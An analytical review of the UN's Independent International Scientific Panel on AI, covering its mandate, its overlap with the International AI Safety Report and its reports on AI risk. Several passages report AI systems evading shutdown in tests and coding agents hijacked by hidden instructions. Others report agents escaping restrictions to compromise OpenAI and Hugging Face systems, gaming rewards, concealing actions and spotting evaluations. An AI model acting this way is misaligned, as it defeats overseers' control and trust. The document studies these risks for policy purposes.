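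Keeping full records of who argued what needs care, because it could make members less willing to change their minds or to say things their governments would dislike. Summaries without names would avoid most of that problem. Pooling donations is also sensible, although there is no public evidence that any donor has earmarked its money.

Virginia Dignum, one of the five researchers, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both connections, but the panel has not made similar disclosures about its members.

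### When could it end?

Sources also disagree about when governments will review the panel. Chatham House says 2028, and the panel's FAQ says 2027. The resolution gives no year. Its last paragraph says that the UN General Assembly, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, "may" decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. That session opens in September 2027 and runs for a year, so a decision could come in either year, though the UN expects the review in 2027.

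The FAQ also says that the second Dialogue will coincide with the review. That can't be quite right, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page puts the Dialogue in May 2027, four months before the session opens. The earlier date makes more sense, since the Dialogue is supposed to inform the review.

If the Assembly takes no decision under the review clause, nothing in the resolution ends the panel or the Dialogue. But the Dialogue's future is less certain than the panel's. It should meet every year, but the resolution sets the occasion only for 2026 and 2027, while panel members have terms until February 2029.

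If governments dropped the Dialogue at the start of the session, the panel could spend about 17 months of its remaining term without the meeting its annual report is written for. It could still publish and brief the Assembly twice a year, but it would lose its main audience of ministers, companies and civil-society groups. Donors may also hesitate to promise money beyond 2027 until they know what governments will decide.

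## What does the panel add on AI risk to the Safety Report and the national institutes?

The panel covers more kinds of harm than the International AI Safety Report, and its members come from more of the world. On the most capable AI systems, though, its July report mostly condensed the Safety Report's findings from five months earlier. The panel also cannot test models, which some national AI safety institutes can do. Its most distinctive work on risk so far is a short brief from September 2026, which drew sharp criticism within weeks.

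### Two reports, one chair

Britain commissioned the Safety Report at its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, has final responsibility for it. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs.

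| | Safety Report, February 2026 | Panel's report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the mandate | The Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Scope | "Emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems | Benefits and risks in seven fields, without military AI |
| Authors | Over 30 writers, led by Bengio | The 40 panel members |
| Role of governments | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The Assembly appoints the members but does not review drafts |
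| Space for loss of control | About eight pages | One short paragraph and scattered remarks |

The Safety Report covers dangerous capabilities in much more detail than the panel does. It has about seven pages on biological and chemical risks and fifty on managing risk, whereas the panel mentions bioengineered agents mainly in a list of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions.

The panel's report and the Safety Report largely agree where they overlap. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), summarises a July discussion in which participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because both reports cover biosecurity, jobs, deepfakes and cyberattacks. But this agreement is weak confirmation of either report, because Bengio leads both and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf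 and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report at least seven times, including in support of the panel's central warning that by the time evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act.

The panel adds more on the harms that the Safety Report leaves out. The 2026 Safety Report dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the panel's work. The panel covers the first three but barely mentions copyright.

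It also better explains how risks vary between countries. According to the United Nations report, AI models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as scams on East African mobile-money platforms. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A laboratory that tests its model only in English would miss these problems. Eight of the panel's 40 members are African, which may help explain why the report includes these cases.

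### The plan for a division of labour

Few people would have designed two yearly expert reports under the same scientist. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) had recommended a quite different arrangement. It drew on a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while states were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact.

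They argued that no single institution could be fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to governments at once. Including more governments wins political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects rigour but excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

So they wanted two processes. At the UN, scientists and governments would write reports together on a wide range of AI issues, over a cycle of several years. A separate body of independent scientists would report every year on advanced AI alone. The network of national institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host that body, although the network's future was uncertain, the OECD was somewhat exclusive and the science council had weaker funding. Britain might have to keep the Safety Report going until one of them was ready.

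Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely technical, scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The resolution created something close to this, a panel of independent experts with a broad remit, a yearly deadline and no government approval. Robert Trager, a core contributor to the plan, tried again in 2025 with the Oxford proposal for a council of states, but governments didn't adopt that either.

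The warning has been about half right. The July report did cover the gravest risks only thinly, and the United States has not accepted the panel. But the September brief was quick and narrow, which the plan's supporters did not expect of the UN. Their own account of the Safety Report's interim edition also shows why governments might have wanted an alternative. The countries involved were mostly rich, Britain set the procedures on its own, and Ireland's representative found the tone "excessively negative".

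The plan suggested that the two processes share advisers or staff without becoming so closely tied that one could compromise the other. Having Bengio in charge of both saves effort and reduces the chance that they contradict each other by accident. But if he misjudges a risk, the mistake could easily end up in both.

### Testing models

Neither report can replace an institute that runs its own tests. In May 2026, the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The panel has no such agreements, so it has to wait for a developer, an institute or an outside researcher to publish something.

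The institutes' access is also limited, since the panel reports that they depend mainly on what developers share. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to the US institute's testing at all. Participants in their July discussion generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to the institutes.

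Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If several institutes sent the panel their results, it could plausibly compare them and might catch what one institute missed.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University, who also co-wrote the brief that compared the panel with older science bodies, described a way to arrange this. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, she distinguished four methods that international bodies already use:

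| Who collects the data | Who analyses it | Coverage | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN | The world as a whole | IPCC |
| UN | UN | Individual countries | Monitoring of food insecurity |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | Countries and the world | WHO monitoring of epidemic risks |
| UN | National bodies | Countries and the world | The World Bank's climate data portal |

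Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to start with a single global assessment, as it did in July. She also wanted a method that the panel could repeat every year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether AI policy is reducing risk. The July report doesn't rate risks on any scale, so readers of the 2027 report will struggle to tell whether risks have fallen.

When national bodies report to the UN, it gets their local knowledge and pays for less of the work. Fournier-Tombs suggests that AI risk institutes, standards bodies and ministries could contribute, but she warns that their reports may be uneven in quality, late or incomplete. A bigger problem for advanced AI is that the most important national assessment would have to come from the US government, which voted against the panel. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable models of 2025, according to figures in the panel's report.

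The panel's July report says little about working with the institutes. It names the AI Safety Institutes Network as one of several venues where developers, governments and scientists meet, and calls these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It also suggests that new national or regional institutes could help countries build expertise. None of the panel's listed secretariat staff come from the institutes. Britain's institute is connected to the panel mainly through Bengio, whose Safety Report it supports, and that connection would end if he left either post.

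### What the panel found in July

The panel's gravest finding in July was that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Attackers have hidden instructions in material that widely used coding agents read, causing the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

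Bengio said at the report's launch that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The claim is true but weak, since science can't give such a guarantee for many technologies, and the observed violations are more informative.

The panel offers little evidence for some of its statements. Its main paragraph on loss of control cites no research. Elsewhere, the panel supports its claim that control methods "remain underdeveloped" with a paper from 2015. The claim may well be right, but a paper that old can hardly establish the state of the field in 2026.

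Its account of AI hacking is stronger, though it relies mainly on Anthropic's own publications and an article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of advanced models, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's figures are some check on Anthropic's, since Mozilla had to fix the bugs. Still, the panel warns that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and its own report depends on it too.

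The panel is also better at describing concentrated power than at suggesting what to do about it. It reports that single companies hold at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in the AI supply chain, and that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. The responses it discusses include shared computing resources, a global fund and open models that countries can adapt. These would widen access to AI but do little to weaken the companies that already lead.

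### The September brief

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, could draw on a real case. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in training and evaluation at OpenAI got around their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

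In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

The panel gives two explanations of the incident. The more ordinary one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The one that worries the panel more is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. One such failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. If the second explanation is right, stronger containment would not be enough, because more capable agents might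 learn to plan around it.

The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It says only that stopping these agents doesn't prove that people could stop more capable ones. This is a reasonable conclusion from one incident, and more useful than the July statement about guarantees.

The panel's comparison of AI with other dangerous industries may matter more to governments. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity all rely on incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The panel points out that no company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every pattern. That is a good argument for sharing reports across borders, though the panel offers such sharing only as an option.

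The brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. It did not investigate the incident itself, so it contributes mostly by interpreting other people's findings and bringing them to governments quickly.

### Misalignment or misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to nearly all of this. They question why the panel began with this incident, and they think the panel presented a familiar failure of security and oversight as a mystery about machines. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, the agents took harmful shortcuts because OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly.

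They are right about some of the language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Yet it writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" for the benefit of the group. This attributes a motive to the agents, and model-generated text is poor evidence of a motive.

Their larger argument is less convincing. A system that takes harmful shortcuts because its developers rewarded the wrong thing is a standard example of misalignment, so corporate fault and misalignment can both explain the same event. The company also controls Bengio's third condition, an environment that allows the behaviour. In the press release, Qinghua Lu, another panel member, called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it", which is close to what the critics want.

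Tucker and colleagues also say that the panel relies on a contested story about catastrophe when corporate liability would already justify action. The panel discusses liability, but notes that courts would have to settle who caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover. This last difficulty is the main weakness in the critics' position, because liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. It therefore matters whether the worst outcomes are plausible, and the panel reports that experts disagree about that and that no reliable estimate exists. Although the brief gives catastrophe a lot of space, the July report gives far more to harms that people already suffer.

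The wording could still have practical consequences. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk helping the company defend itself. They mainly criticise how AI companies describe the incident, but the panel also uses "misaligned". The panel could answer much of this objection by stating, for each failure it describes, which decision by the developer made it possible.

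### Do governments act on it?

The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, rejects the whole approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that his government opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS concluded that US opposition substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, and that the Dialogue was valuable mainly as a signal of political will.

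The US government's later conduct mostly supports that assessment. It opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. It did send a representative to the Geneva Dialogue in July, but at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Yet the June executive order on early access to models shows that the government takes some of these risks seriously at home, so its objection is at least partly to the UN's role.

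China supports UN governance of AI and says it should not be reserved for a group of wealthy nations. CSIS attributes this partly to a wish to weaken American leadership and gain influence. China has also been building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. By the summer of 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. China's support for the UN process is therefore weak evidence that it will act on the panel's findings.

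Many other governments mainly want the UN's help with skills, computing power and institutions. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put this capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel was set up to inform governments, but on this evidence its warnings about dangerous AI appeal more to most other groups.

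Capacity-building and safety overlap more than the ranking suggests. The panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Helping a country test AI systems in its own languages would both build capacity and improve safety. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the panel's report had already moved the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building and into safety and security, although others found the talk in Geneva abstract.

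Support for the panel and interest in its work are easier to find than policies that act on its findings. For example, the European Union's representative in Geneva stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the September brief came out.

Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the OpenAI incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. The panel did not necessarily prompt these inquiries. Unlike the panel, such investigators can often compel a company to hand over documents. If they publish what they obtain, the panel will have evidence that the developer did not select.
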